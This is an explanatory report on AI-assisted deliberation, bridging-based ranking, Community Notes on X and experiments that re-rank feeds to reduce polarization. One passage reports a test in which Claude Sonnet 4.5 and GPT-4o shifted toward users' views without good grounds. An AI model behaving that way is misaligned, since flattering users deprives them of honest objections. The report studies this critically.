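To see whose views the statements reflected, the researchers used a language model to place each text on a line from disagreement to agreement. They then estimated how much weight $w$ the statement gave to the minority. In simplified form,

$$s = w\,m + (1-w)\,M$$

where $s$ is the position of the statement, $m$ the average position of the minority's opinions and $M$ that of the majority's. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the original statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. If the two neighbours against closing the street are at 0.2 on the line and the other three are at 0.8, this change moves the statement from about 0.63 to 0.58.

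Criticism therefore moved the text slightly towards the minority, but people's own opinions more often moved towards the majority. Among discussions that began with a disagreement, the majority grew in 29% to 32% and the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

We can't tell from a statement's position on the line whether it includes the minority's reasons. If one neighbour opposes the closure because a carer drives to her house every morning, a statement supporting closure "with some exceptions" could be at the right point on the line without mentioning carers. Outside raters saw no difference between the AI and the human mediators in whether their statements included the minority view. The voting rule doesn't guarantee the minority any weight either, because three neighbours who rank the drafts alike can outvote the other two on every pair.

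Prediction errors could also reduce someone's influence. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the Habermas Machine infers people's preferences among drafts instead of asking for them. A wrong prediction can eliminate a draft before anyone sees it. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, such errors may be more common for people who write in non-standard English, and one remedy would be to let members see and correct the predictions.

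### A list that represents groups in proportion

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single text with a short list of statements that represents opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. A list of $k$ statements for $n$ people should match about $n/k$ people to each statement. The list fails if some group of at least $n/k$ people would all rate one other statement at or above a certain level, while each of them rates their matched statement below that level.

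For example, suppose ten neighbours want a list of five statements, each representing two people. Six want the street closed to cars, two want it left open, and two want it closed only at weekends. A list of five arguments for full closure would fail. The two who prefer weekend closure might rate their matched statements 2 out of 6, although both would give a 6 to a statement supporting it. As a fifth of the group, they are entitled to one of the five places. A list with three statements for full closure, one for leaving the street open and one for weekend closure would pass if everyone gave their own side's statements a 6. A single neighbour who wanted a tram line would have no claim to a place, since each place represents two people.

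The condition is weaker than it may sound, because a group has no complaint once any one of its members is matched to a good enough statement. If one of the two weekend supporters loved a statement about full closure and was matched to it, the other could be left with a poor match.

Fish and colleagues build the list one statement at a time. They look for a statement and a group of $n/k$ people such that the least satisfied person in the group rates the statement as highly as possible. They add that statement to the list, set the group aside, and repeat the search with everyone else.

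To see why this works, suppose a group of $n/k$ people would all have rated some missing statement at least 5, but all ended up with statements they rate below 5. Just before the procedure set aside the first of them, the whole group was still available, so it could have chosen the missing statement. It would have chosen something else only if everyone matched to that choice also rated it at least 5. The first person set aside would then have rated their statement at least 5, which contradicts the assumption.

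The proof assumes that a language model can find the best possible statement and predict everyone's ratings perfectly. In tests on opinions about abortion, GPT-4o's predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6. When two real ratings differed, it put them in the right order 87% of the time.

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues surveyed 100 Americans about abortion policy and used the procedure to produce five statements. Three were clearly pro-choice and one was clearly pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but support for legal abortion in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 Americans then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of the 100, 84 said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two of seven levels.

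A much simpler method did almost as well. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the survey answers and asked it directly for five statements, 78 people felt represented at those levels. The researchers also looked for groups that would have preferred a statement from the other list. The largest such group had five people under the new procedure and nine under the simple method, well short of the 20 needed for a failure. The group of five would have felt "exceptionally" represented by a statement that abortion should be a crime in all cases. A list of five statements does not protect an opinion held by 5% of people, however strongly they hold it.

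A list can also mislead readers about how common each opinion is. If nine neighbours want the street closed and one doesn't, two statements of equal length make them look evenly divided. In *Generative Social Choice*, a follow-up to a paper with a similar title, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) therefore divide the words in proportion to support, so the majority's view would get nine tenths of the text. They also proved that the guarantee weakens only gradually as the model's predictions get worse. Their system did better than four simpler methods on satisfaction and proportionality in tests on drug reviews and an online consultation about improving a city. These were existing texts, so the measure of satisfaction depended on a model's estimates of what the writers would think.

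### When one text is enough

A shared statement and a list of conflicting demands suit different purposes. Tenants writing to their landlord need a single letter, because a list would weaken their position. A council deciding what to do about a street would learn more from a list, because a statement that everyone accepts may leave out the question the council has to settle.

The choice also changes who has influence. If Fish and colleagues' procedure produced only one statement, it would follow the worst-off-first rule, so one neighbour who hated every mention of closure could keep the subject out of the text. The Habermas Machine would let the majority override that neighbour.

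Opinions can also disappear when a system combines them in stages. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in two more stages. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage, making the process easier to check. But if 100 residents oppose a plan and are spread evenly, each table has one opponent. Every table could produce a statement that suits the other nine and omits the objection, which would then not reach the later stages. If the system instead drew ten statements from all 1,000 residents at once, the same 100 people would be a large enough group for one of the statements to represent them.

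### What summaries leave out

Most organisations that use AI to read public comments will probably just ask a model for a summary. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on this task, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. They collected thousands of written opinions from Americans and asked other participants to judge how well sample summaries represented their own views. They then trained a small model on these judgements and used it to score every summary from 0 to 1.

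The researchers collected 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, then compared how well summaries covered minority and other opinions. In one comparison, the minority was people who thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. Their coverage scores were lower by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. In the other, software picked out opinions with unusual content, such as the idea that tariffs help restart conversations about race. The average gap was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers picked opinions at random instead, the gap was at most 0.002.

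These gaps are notable because the overall scores of the best and worst models differed by only 0.07. The two definitions also picked out mostly different people. Those who felt they were in a minority often expressed common views hesitantly, and summaries may leave out hesitant writing. People whose ideas were actually unusual often didn't realise it.

Part of the gap could come from the scoring model, whose scores correlated only moderately with those of human judges (about 0.48) and which might miss an unusual opinion even when the summary includes it. A short summary also has to leave something out. It would be reasonable to give a rare view less space, but not to omit it from a document meant to inform policy.

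Letting people criticise the draft is a promising remedy, since minority views gained weight in the Habermas Machine's second round. But it takes time, because people have to read and respond to each version. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, so that human attention no longer limits participation. However, a representative that misunderstands someone would also misjudge whether a draft treats them fairly, so people would still need to check the result.

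*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away, even a proportional summary of the participants' views would underrepresent them.

### Consensus or visible disagreement

Critics also question whether a mediator should seek agreement at all. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue that AI systems should bring disagreement into the open. They are mainly concerned with assistants that tell each user what they want to hear. If an assistant tells a neighbour who favours closing the street that closure is sensible, and tells a neighbour who opposes it the reverse, it has expressed both views but neither neighbour has met an objection. Vishwarupe and colleagues want assistants to admit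 the limits of a view, point out conflicts between values, and change position only when given a reason.

Vishwarupe and colleagues ran a small test on contested questions, with 198 trials of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 of GPT-4o. Both models tended to move towards the user's view without giving good grounds for the change. The test did not involve groups, so it is only indirect evidence about systems that draft joint statements. The researchers also accept that methods for combining preferences remain necessary.

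*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an objection to the Habermas Machine by Volpe (2025), who argued that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised around consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's autonomy in discussion. Searching for the most acceptable text also favours vague statements. All five neighbours might endorse "we want a street that is safe and accessible", which doesn't mention cars.

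The system's developers have replied that common ground can include a clear account of what people disagree about. A statement could say that all five neighbours want slower traffic but are split three to two on closing the street. The experiments give some evidence that people endorse these texts for good reasons. In about two thirds of discussions, participants said the final statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did, although in 60% they said their view had not changed. At least some participants must therefore have kept the same view and found that the statement expressed it better than they had. But the developers warn that optimising for endorsement in much larger groups could produce short, bland statements.

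Training can make this problem worse. *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) trains a model by having two copies of it argue from opposing positions, with no reward if they fail to agree within seven turns. This improved the model's ability to resolve simulated conflicts, but the model can never earn a reward for correctly concluding that two people can't agree.

An AI can also add disagreement to a discussion. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) presents a tool that listens to a meeting and suggests what absent people might say. Participants in a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability said that the tool raised perspectives they had not considered, but that some of its contributions were too general. A simulated objection can remind a group that someone is missing, but it is a poor substitute for asking that person.

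In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) defend AI-assisted deliberation on the grounds that good deliberation changes disagreements instead of suppressing them. They add that people may prefer agreement to a productive argument, which is a problem for any system that selects drafts by predicted approval. Such a system may write a draft that states the disagreement plainly and still select one that plays it down. A designer who wants the final text to show the disagreement has to require it, for example by ruling out any draft that omits a position held by at least a fifth of the group.

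## How bridging-based ranking works

A system can also look for common ground in what people have already written. In the neighbourhood forum with several thousand members, it would choose which posts to show first instead of drafting a joint statement. Most social media platforms use *engagement-based ranking*, which orders posts by how likely each user is to click, reply, share or keep watching. *Bridging-based ranking* orders them by signs that they win approval or understanding across groups that usually disagree.

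Aviv Ovadya introduced the term "bridging-based ranking" in 2022. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, extended the idea to anything that directs people's attention, including search engines, public consultations and human facilitators. They argue that systems that reward attention have a "bias toward division", because sensational and inflammatory posts attract attention and crowd out attempts to talk across a divide. Some earlier tools took a similar approach. Polis, which Taiwan has used for consultations on digital policy, groups participants by how they vote on one another's comments and highlights the comments that do well in every group.

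### Approval on both sides

Suppose 16 forum members vote on two posts about traffic. Twelve usually vote one way and the other four the opposite way.

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in the larger group | 12 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Approval in the smaller group | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Average approval | 75% | 62.5% |
| Lower of the two groups' rates | 0% | 58% |

Ranking by average approval puts A first, while ranking by the lower of the two groups' approval rates puts B first. The second method applies the worst-off-first rule to groups instead of people. It gives each member of the smaller group more influence, because one vote moves that group's rate by 25 points and the larger group's by only about 8.

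An engagement-based system would personalize the order. If it counted approval as engagement and predicted each person's reaction from the reactions of people with similar tastes, it would show A first to the twelve and B first to the four. Everyone would get a post they probably like, but the twelve would be less likely to see B, which appeals to both groups. If the system also counted angry replies, it might show A to the four as well.

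### How Community Notes separates helpfulness from viewpoint

The best-known bridging system is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. The program began in 2021 under the name Birdwatch, and at first a note needed "helpful" ratings from 84% of its raters. It switched to bridging in early March 2022, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026). Facebook and TikTok have since adopted the same core algorithm.

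In the forum example we knew who was on which side. Community Notes has to work this out from the ratings alone. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, predict the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The overall mean $\mu$ measures how favourable ratings are in general, and the rater's intercept $i_u$ measures how lenient that rater is. The viewpoint factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a single line with zero in the middle. Their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero, so it captures the rater's agreement with the note's viewpoint. The note's intercept $i_n$ is the approval that the other terms don't explain, and it is the note's helpfulness score.

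The algorithm looks for the values that minimize

$$\sum_{u,n} e_{un}^2 \;+\; 0.15\Big(\mu^2+\sum_n i_n^2+\sum_u i_u^2\Big) \;+\; 0.03\Big(\sum_n f_n^2+\sum_u f_u^2\Big)$$

Here $e_{un}$ is the gap between a real rating and the predicted one, and the other terms penalize large intercepts and viewpoint factors. With the weights that Wojcik and colleagues chose, 0.15 and 0.03, the penalty on an intercept is five times the penalty on a viewpoint factor of the same size. Fitting the model therefore attributes ratings to viewpoints where possible, and a note gets a high intercept only if people with different viewpoints liked it.

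Suppose A and B are notes, the twelve raters sit at $+1$ on the line, the four sit at $-1$, and all are equally lenient. Let $\mu$ be 0.17, which is close to the algorithm's estimate from X's full data. Without the penalties, $\mu + i_n + f_n$ must equal the larger group's approval rate and $\mu + i_n - f_n$ the smaller group's. The intercept $i_n$ is then the average of the two rates minus $\mu$, which is $0.5 - 0.17 = 0.33$ for A and $0.67 - 0.17 = 0.50$ for B. The penalties barely change A's score and lower B's to 0.49. A note needs at least 0.40, so X would show B but not A.

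The result rightly doesn't depend on the size of the groups. But the intercept averages the two groups' rates, so it is a less strict test than the lower rate alone. A note approved by all twelve people in the larger group and only one of the four in the smaller group would score 0.45 and pass, even though the other three rejected it.

The procedure that Wojcik and colleagues describe has four steps:

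1. Leave out notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten.
2. Fit the model and label the notes. An intercept of 0.40 or more means "helpful", −0.08 or less means "not helpful", and anything between means "needs more ratings".
3. Remove raters whose early ratings matched fewer than 66% of these labels, along with people who wrote too many unhelpful notes.
4. Fit the model again without them and assign the final labels.

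In the 2022 data, the third step removed about half of the raters. X now runs several versions of the model for different topics and groups of users, and also requires a note's viewpoint factor to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. X keeps updating the scores, so a note can appear and later vanish. Outsiders can check this because X publishes the code and the ratings. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reproduced the algorithm and matched the official label for 99.8% of notes.

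### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, approved AI programs have been able to propose notes. They can search for eligible posts and submit notes through an interface described in X's developer documentation. Only people rate the notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed this division of labour a few months earlier. In February 2026, X added notes that an AI drafts and contributors improve through ratings and suggestions, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*.

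AI now writes about half of the Community Notes that readers see on X. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the program, found in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that their own AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026 while using only 22% of the ratings. The news site Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May, and objected that a project meant to broaden the range of voices now depends on so few.

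Raters seem to like AI-written notes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran an AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated the AI's notes higher on average, with a gap of about 10 percentage points among centrists and the smallest gap on the right. When the researchers rescored the notes using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI still scored slightly higher (0.21 versus 0.18). Raters also more often said that the AI's notes used neutral language and good sources.

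Human raters also catch mistakes. CJR, a journalism magazine, found an AI-written note that called Donald Trump a "private citizen", and raters kept it from appearing.

Raters can't correct the AI's choice of posts. The AI writer that Miller and colleagues built predicts which posts are likely to end up with a successful note, drops drafts that will probably fail, and deletes its own notes when early ratings are bad. This saves volunteers' time, but it also gives the AI an incentive to avoid any subject on which raters split, so notes that X already tends not to show might no longer be written. That doesn't seem to have happened to politics as a whole. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that X showed 15.8% of AI notes on political topics and 5.7% of human ones, though the AI writers may have picked easier cases.

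### Ranking posts that nobody has rated

Community Notes can wait for ratings before showing a note, but a feed has to rank new posts immediately. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested two designs that score posts based on their text. These designs were part of a field experiment in which altered feeds slightly reduced affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other.

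One design uses classifiers, programs that score a text for particular attributes. Google's Jigsaw unit built classifiers for attributes such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and the feed ranks posts higher if their average score is high. A variant subtracts the average score for attributes such as insult and moral outrage. The scores measure how a post reads, so the design relies on the assumption that posts which read this way help people understand each other. A courteous argument for a policy the other side detests could score well, while an angry complaint about a pothole that the whole street wants fixed could score badly.

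The other design asks a language model whether a post would be "valuable, interesting, and engaging" to the average Republican and to the average Democrat. It then replaces posts about political or social issues with others on such issues that the model rates as meeting this standard for both. The score is the model's guess about approval, and no Republican or Democrat has to confirm it. The design also assumes that an average person can represent a party. The average member of the larger forum group approves of post B, but five of its twelve members don't.

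Community Notes uses real people's judgements, which is a considerable advantage. But like the language model design, it relies on the assumption that approval from both sides is a sign of better understanding between them. Two people can approve of the same note and think no better of each other. Ovadya and Thorburn treat such approval as one possible signal of bridging and call for research on how well such signals track the actual goal.

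### What the notes have achieved on X

Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes on Twitter users outside the program. Some saw only a potentially misleading post, and others saw it with a note. In a survey of 7,387 people, notes picked by a bridging algorithm made readers 41% less likely to agree with the post's claim, compared with 22% for notes picked by the old 84% rule. More people also found the bridging notes helpful, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans. The researchers used this survey to choose their algorithm, and choosing that way tends to overstate the chosen algorithm's effect. In a second survey, its notes reduced agreement by 26%, which is probably the better estimate.

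Notes also reduce sharing. When Twitter showed notes to a random subset of users, those users were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the post than users who weren't shown them. Miller and colleagues cite later studies in which reposts fell by 46% once a note appeared and notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average.

But notes often come late. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, found that in early 2025 half of the successful notes appeared more than 15 hours after the original post. If a post gets 80% of its reposts before the note appears, cutting the rest by 46% reduces the total by only about 9%. X announced a pilot of a new scoring method in November 2025 after complaints about slowness, according to *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025).

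Most notes never appear. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined all the notes up to March 2025 that called a post misleading, and found that X had shown 12%, labelled 3% unhelpful, and left the other 85% without a verdict. Many of those 85% may not deserve to appear, and many have had too few readers. Miller and colleagues report that a note effectively needs ten ratings to succeed, and that 54% of the notes still waiting for a verdict have fewer.

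Twitter developed the algorithm in the United States, where one line from left to right describes much of politics. To see whether it works elsewhere, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimated people's politics in 13 countries, including Japan, Brazil, Israel and Poland, from the members of parliament they follow. In every country, the line the algorithm inferred matched the main political divide. The system therefore finds notes with support on both sides, but fewer of them during elections.

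| Election | Election notes shown | All notes shown in the same period |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

For notes about scams and impersonation, the figure was 39%.

### Easy agreement

On X, a note warning of a scam passes easily because hardly anyone favours scams. This is useful, since the note might keep somebody from losing money. In a feed, the same tendency could fill the top of the screen with posts on which there was no disagreement to bridge. Both forum groups would approve of a post about a found cat, and a rule based only on approval can't distinguish that post from a hard-won compromise about traffic.

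Ovadya and Thorburn reply that bridging is meant to help people disagree with more understanding and respect, not to remove conflict or make everyone believe the same things. But a designer has to build that intention into the score. The language model design in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge does part of this by replacing political posts only with other political posts, though the vaguest political post might still score highest. Blandness is less of a danger in Community Notes, because a note has to be specific about the post it appears under.

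### Which division counts

A bridging score depends on how the designer or the algorithm divides people into groups. Suppose the ten forum members who approved of post B all live in the town centre, and the six who didn't all live on the outskirts. If the members are grouped by where they live, B has the approval of 100% of one group and 0% of the other. Post A, which twelve members approved, has 70% approval in the centre and 83% on the outskirts. A is now the bridging post, even though no votes have changed.

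X's line has this problem too. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model to 213 million ratings and gave every rater and note a position on two lines instead of one. The second line clearly improved predictions of ratings left out of the fitting, while a third added almost nothing. The second line also improved predictions about COVID and Ukraine notes when they estimated raters' positions only from notes on other topics, so it reflects more than a note's subject. They interpret it as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. They infer this from where topics fall on the line, and no rater answered a question about trust.

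Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X had shown 71.5% of those that also divided raters least on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most. Adding the second line to X's model would not get the most divisive notes shown, because their intercepts stay low either way. Someone would have to decide whether to require agreement on both lines, which would make the rule stricter than it is now, or accept agreement on either, which would make it looser.

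People outside the main division can fare even worse. Suppose both forum groups like a post proposing to replace the disabled parking bays with flower beds. The post bridges their divide at the expense of the few members who need the bays. Treating those members as a third group would protect them, but if a post's score is its lowest approval rate in any group, each recognized group gets a veto, and a forum can't give a veto to everyone who asks.

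The filter for unreliable raters adds to the difficulty. X leaves out ratings from anyone who matches fewer than two thirds of the labels, which may include people whose sincere views rarely prevail, because the filter doesn't distinguish them from people who rate in bad faith.

Small language communities are short of raters. X showed 7.8% of Greek notes, compared with 10.9% of all notes, but a typical Greek note received 19 ratings, against 37 for a typical note overall. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.7%. Of the ten language communities they examined, only Hindi remained below the overall rate. In Germany, the research institute IDZ (2025) found that 91% of German notes do not get enough votes, and pointed to low participation combined with the need for raters from different political camps. More raters would help in these cases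 without any change to the rule.

### True notes that one side rejects

The algorithm never checks whether a note is true. If a candidate falsely claims to have won a district and a note links to the official count, the candidate's supporters can keep the note from appearing by rating it unhelpful. According to R Street, the current system holds back a note when its support comes mainly from one side, even if most of its ratings are positive. The campaign group CCDH (2024) complained that misleading posts about controversial subjects such as the UK riots rarely, if ever, carried notes.

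A missing note may make a false claim more believable, not just leave it uncorrected. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research in which warnings on some false headlines made those without warnings seem more accurate. Readers who are used to seeing notes could assume that an election post without one has been checked and found accurate.

Defenders can answer that the notes that pass are reliable. In one study that Miller and colleagues cite, 97% of a set of notes about COVID and vaccines were entirely accurate. Wojcik and colleagues deliberately penalized intercepts heavily because they thought showing a bad note was worse than missing a good one. ISD, a research organization that studies extremism and disinformation, also finds that people across the political spectrum appear to trust the notes. If a platform overruled one side's raters, it might lose that trust, and the notes might stop influencing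 the people who most need them.

This is a good argument for using bridging to choose corrections that people will accept, but not for making it the only way to correct anything. An official vote count is no less certain because one party dislikes it, and a platform could show such facts on grounds other than bridging. Meta instead ended its third-party fact-checking in the United States as it introduced Community Notes. Tech Policy Press' *Community Notes and its Narrow Understanding of Disinformation* questions whether moderation of disinformation should aim for consensus at all.

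### Blocking a note on purpose

When a rule requires support from both sides, either side can easily block a note but will struggle to push one through alone. In the forum example, note B scored 0.49. If one of its three supporters in the smaller group switched to voting against it, its score would fall to 0.37, below the 0.40 threshold, and it would no longer be shown. If one supporter in the larger group switched instead, the score would stay above 0.40.

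In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the Community Notes algorithm on simulated ratings, so they knew how helpful each note really was. When 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm missed only 1.3% of the helpful ones. When ratings were as sparse and uneven as on X, it missed at least 30% to 40% of them, even though all the raters were still honest.

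The researchers then added raters who deliberately marked down helpful notes. When about 12% of raters did this to every helpful note, the algorithm stopped showing helpful notes. The filter had removed most of these raters at lower percentages, but now there were enough of them to shift the labels it uses to evaluate all raters. When about 20% coordinated against notes with one political leaning, the algorithm stopped showing those notes and the rest were unaffected. As few as 5% could suppress 90% of the targeted notes under some combinations of polarization among honest raters and bias in which notes honest raters chose to rate.

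More than a million people have rated notes on X, so a fifth of all raters would be more than 200,000 people. But an attack depends more on the number of ratings than on the number of people casting them. According to *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026), a small minority of users casts a disproportionate share of the ratings, and these users are more politically polarized than the rest.

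Truong and colleagues simulated the core algorithm but not all the checks X has since added, so the thresholds may be higher in practice. In the simulated attack, the share of targeted notes that appeared fell from about 20% to 1%. Anyone who can identify the targeted group's notes can look for such a drop in X's public data. Truong and colleagues also suggest encouraging volunteers to rate notes regardless of the notes' political leaning, since the algorithm was hardest to disrupt when honest raters did so.

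## What happened when feeds were re-ranked for the common good

People may see hostile posts because a platform's algorithm selects those posts or because they follow hostile people. A new ranking can only address the first cause. Milli, Carroll and colleagues separated the two causes in a February 2023 study of 806 Twitter users (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets, with the two sets mixed in random order.

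### What engagement-based ranking amplifies

The table shows how the tweets the algorithm selected differed from the newest ones. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how far ratings typically lie from their average.

| Users' rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the user's political opponents | +0.24 |
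| Anger the user felt | +0.27 |
| How the user felt about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Twitter's tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-based feed. But users told Milli and colleagues that they wanted the political tweets it selected less than the newest political tweets. So time spent is an unreliable guide even to what one user wants, apart from any effects on other people.

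An obvious remedy is to rank by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by scoring each of a person's twenty or so tweets 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and keeping the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based one, but it was less partisan mainly because it held fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. Hostility toward the user's own side also fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same, perhaps because users who ask for fewer insults mean fewer insults to their own side.

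The rule did better if, when two tweets had the same score, it chose the one without hostility toward opponents instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without filling the feed with tweets from the user's own side. Only three scores were possible, so ties were common and the tie-breaker had a lot of influence, even though each user's wishes still came first. The test used a very small pool of tweets, half of them picked for engagement, so a platform with millions to choose from might get different results.

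### Five rankers on three platforms

The audit compared feeds at one moment. To find out whether a different feed changes people, Stray and colleagues ran the Prosocial Ranking Challenge with 9,386 American adults from September 2024 to February 2025, which included the presidential election. They tested five ranking algorithms, three from a competition they held and two of their own.

Participants installed a browser extension that worked on Facebook, X and Reddit. It intercepted the first few dozen posts that the platform sent and passed them to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts. The extension then displayed the result. The control group's posts also went through the server but returned unchanged after the same delay, so slower loading can't explain any difference between the groups.

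Of the five rankers, two used the bridging classifiers and one used a language model's predictions of approval from both parties. The fourth, Challenging Stereotypes, looked for posts that contradict what people expect of each party, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician. The fifth, Add News, drew on 95 outlets with high reliability ratings, taking half its posts from moderate sources and a quarter each from the left and the right.

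| Ranker | What it did to the feed | Change in polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones predicted to appeal to both parties | −0.011 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with surprising ones | −0.020 |
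| Add News | Inserted news posts, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

The last column is in standard deviations. It comes from two kinds of survey question. A *feeling thermometer* asks how warmly someone feels toward a party's voters, from 0 (very cold) through 50 (neutral) to 100 (very warm). A person who gives their own party 75 and the other party 35 has a gap of 40 points, which was about average in this study. The other questions ask how comfortable people are having friends from each party. If $T$ and $F$ are the answers to the two kinds of question, each converted to a common scale, the index is

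$$\frac{(T_{\text{own}} - T_{\text{other}}) + (F_{\text{own}} - F_{\text{other}})}{2}$$

Participants answered questions at sign-up, in the week before the election, and shortly before the January inauguration. Stray and colleagues compared how much the answers changed in the treated groups and the control group.

### What happened to polarization

In the comparison planned in advance, which covered all five rankers, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.051 to −0.003. The thermometer gap alone fell by 1.5 points, but this was narrowly not statistically significant at the 5% level.

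Participants felt slightly warmer toward the other party and slightly cooler toward their own, by about the same amount. Some of the improvement came from people liking their own side less, which improves the index score as much as liking the other side more. Participants also became a little more likely to say that most people can be trusted, by 1.7 points out of 100. The researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for political violence or knowledge of the news.

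Only two rankers, "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", had individually significant effects on polarization. Promoting bridging attributes alone did not, nor did ranking by predicted approval on both sides. These two designs rely most directly on bridging, so the experiment gives little support to either one by itself. But the estimates are too imprecise to show that they fail. For example, the two rankers that used bridging classifiers were not statistically distinguishable from each other.

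Diverse Approval may have done worse because of how it was implemented. It began a month later than the classifier rankers, and later still on Facebook, though Add News started on the same dates and did better. Stray and colleagues also did not systematically check whether the language model's predictions matched what Republicans and Democrats value.

The success of Add News is hard to explain, since people who saw more news did no better at telling true headlines from false ones. The news posts may have helped by replacing worse content, but the experiment did not test this. An earlier experiment by Levy, in which people subscribed to news outlets with opposing political views, reduced polarization by a similar 0.03 standard deviations.

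All five estimates point toward less polarization. That is reassuring, but less so than agreement among five separate experiments would be, because all the rankers shared one control group. The researchers also tested about ten main outcomes, which raises the odds that one would pass the 5% threshold by luck.

### Why other experiments found more, or nothing

A shorter experiment on X seems to have produced a larger shift. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a language model to score political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship, and to flag posts that expressed at least four. For a week in the summer of 2024, they moved flagged posts far down some participants' feeds and added extra ones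 to others'. Each group had its own control group, and 1,256 people finished the study.

Seeing fewer flagged posts made people 2.1 points warmer toward the other party, and seeing more made them 2.5 points colder. In surveys inside the feed, reported anger fell by 5 points out of 100 when people saw fewer flagged posts and rose by 5 when they saw more. The researchers removed nothing, so someone who kept scrolling could still find the flagged posts. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they chose this approach because they were wary of censorship concerns.

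Stray and colleagues describe their 1.5-point change as similar to this 2.1-point change, but theirs is a change in the gap between warmth toward one's own party and warmth toward the other, while the 2.1 points cover only warmth toward the other party. If about half of the change in the gap came from warmth toward the other party, the comparable figure is less than 1 point.

Different exposure could explain this. Piccardi and colleagues asked people to use X every day and only in the browser, and recruited only those whose feeds were at least 5% political. Participants had X open for an average of 44 minutes a day, and the extension moved down an average of 85 flagged posts. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, people used the three platforms on desktop for a total of about 8.5 minutes a day, and their phones showed the usual feeds. But Piccardi and colleagues last measured participants the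 day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows whether that shift would have lasted.

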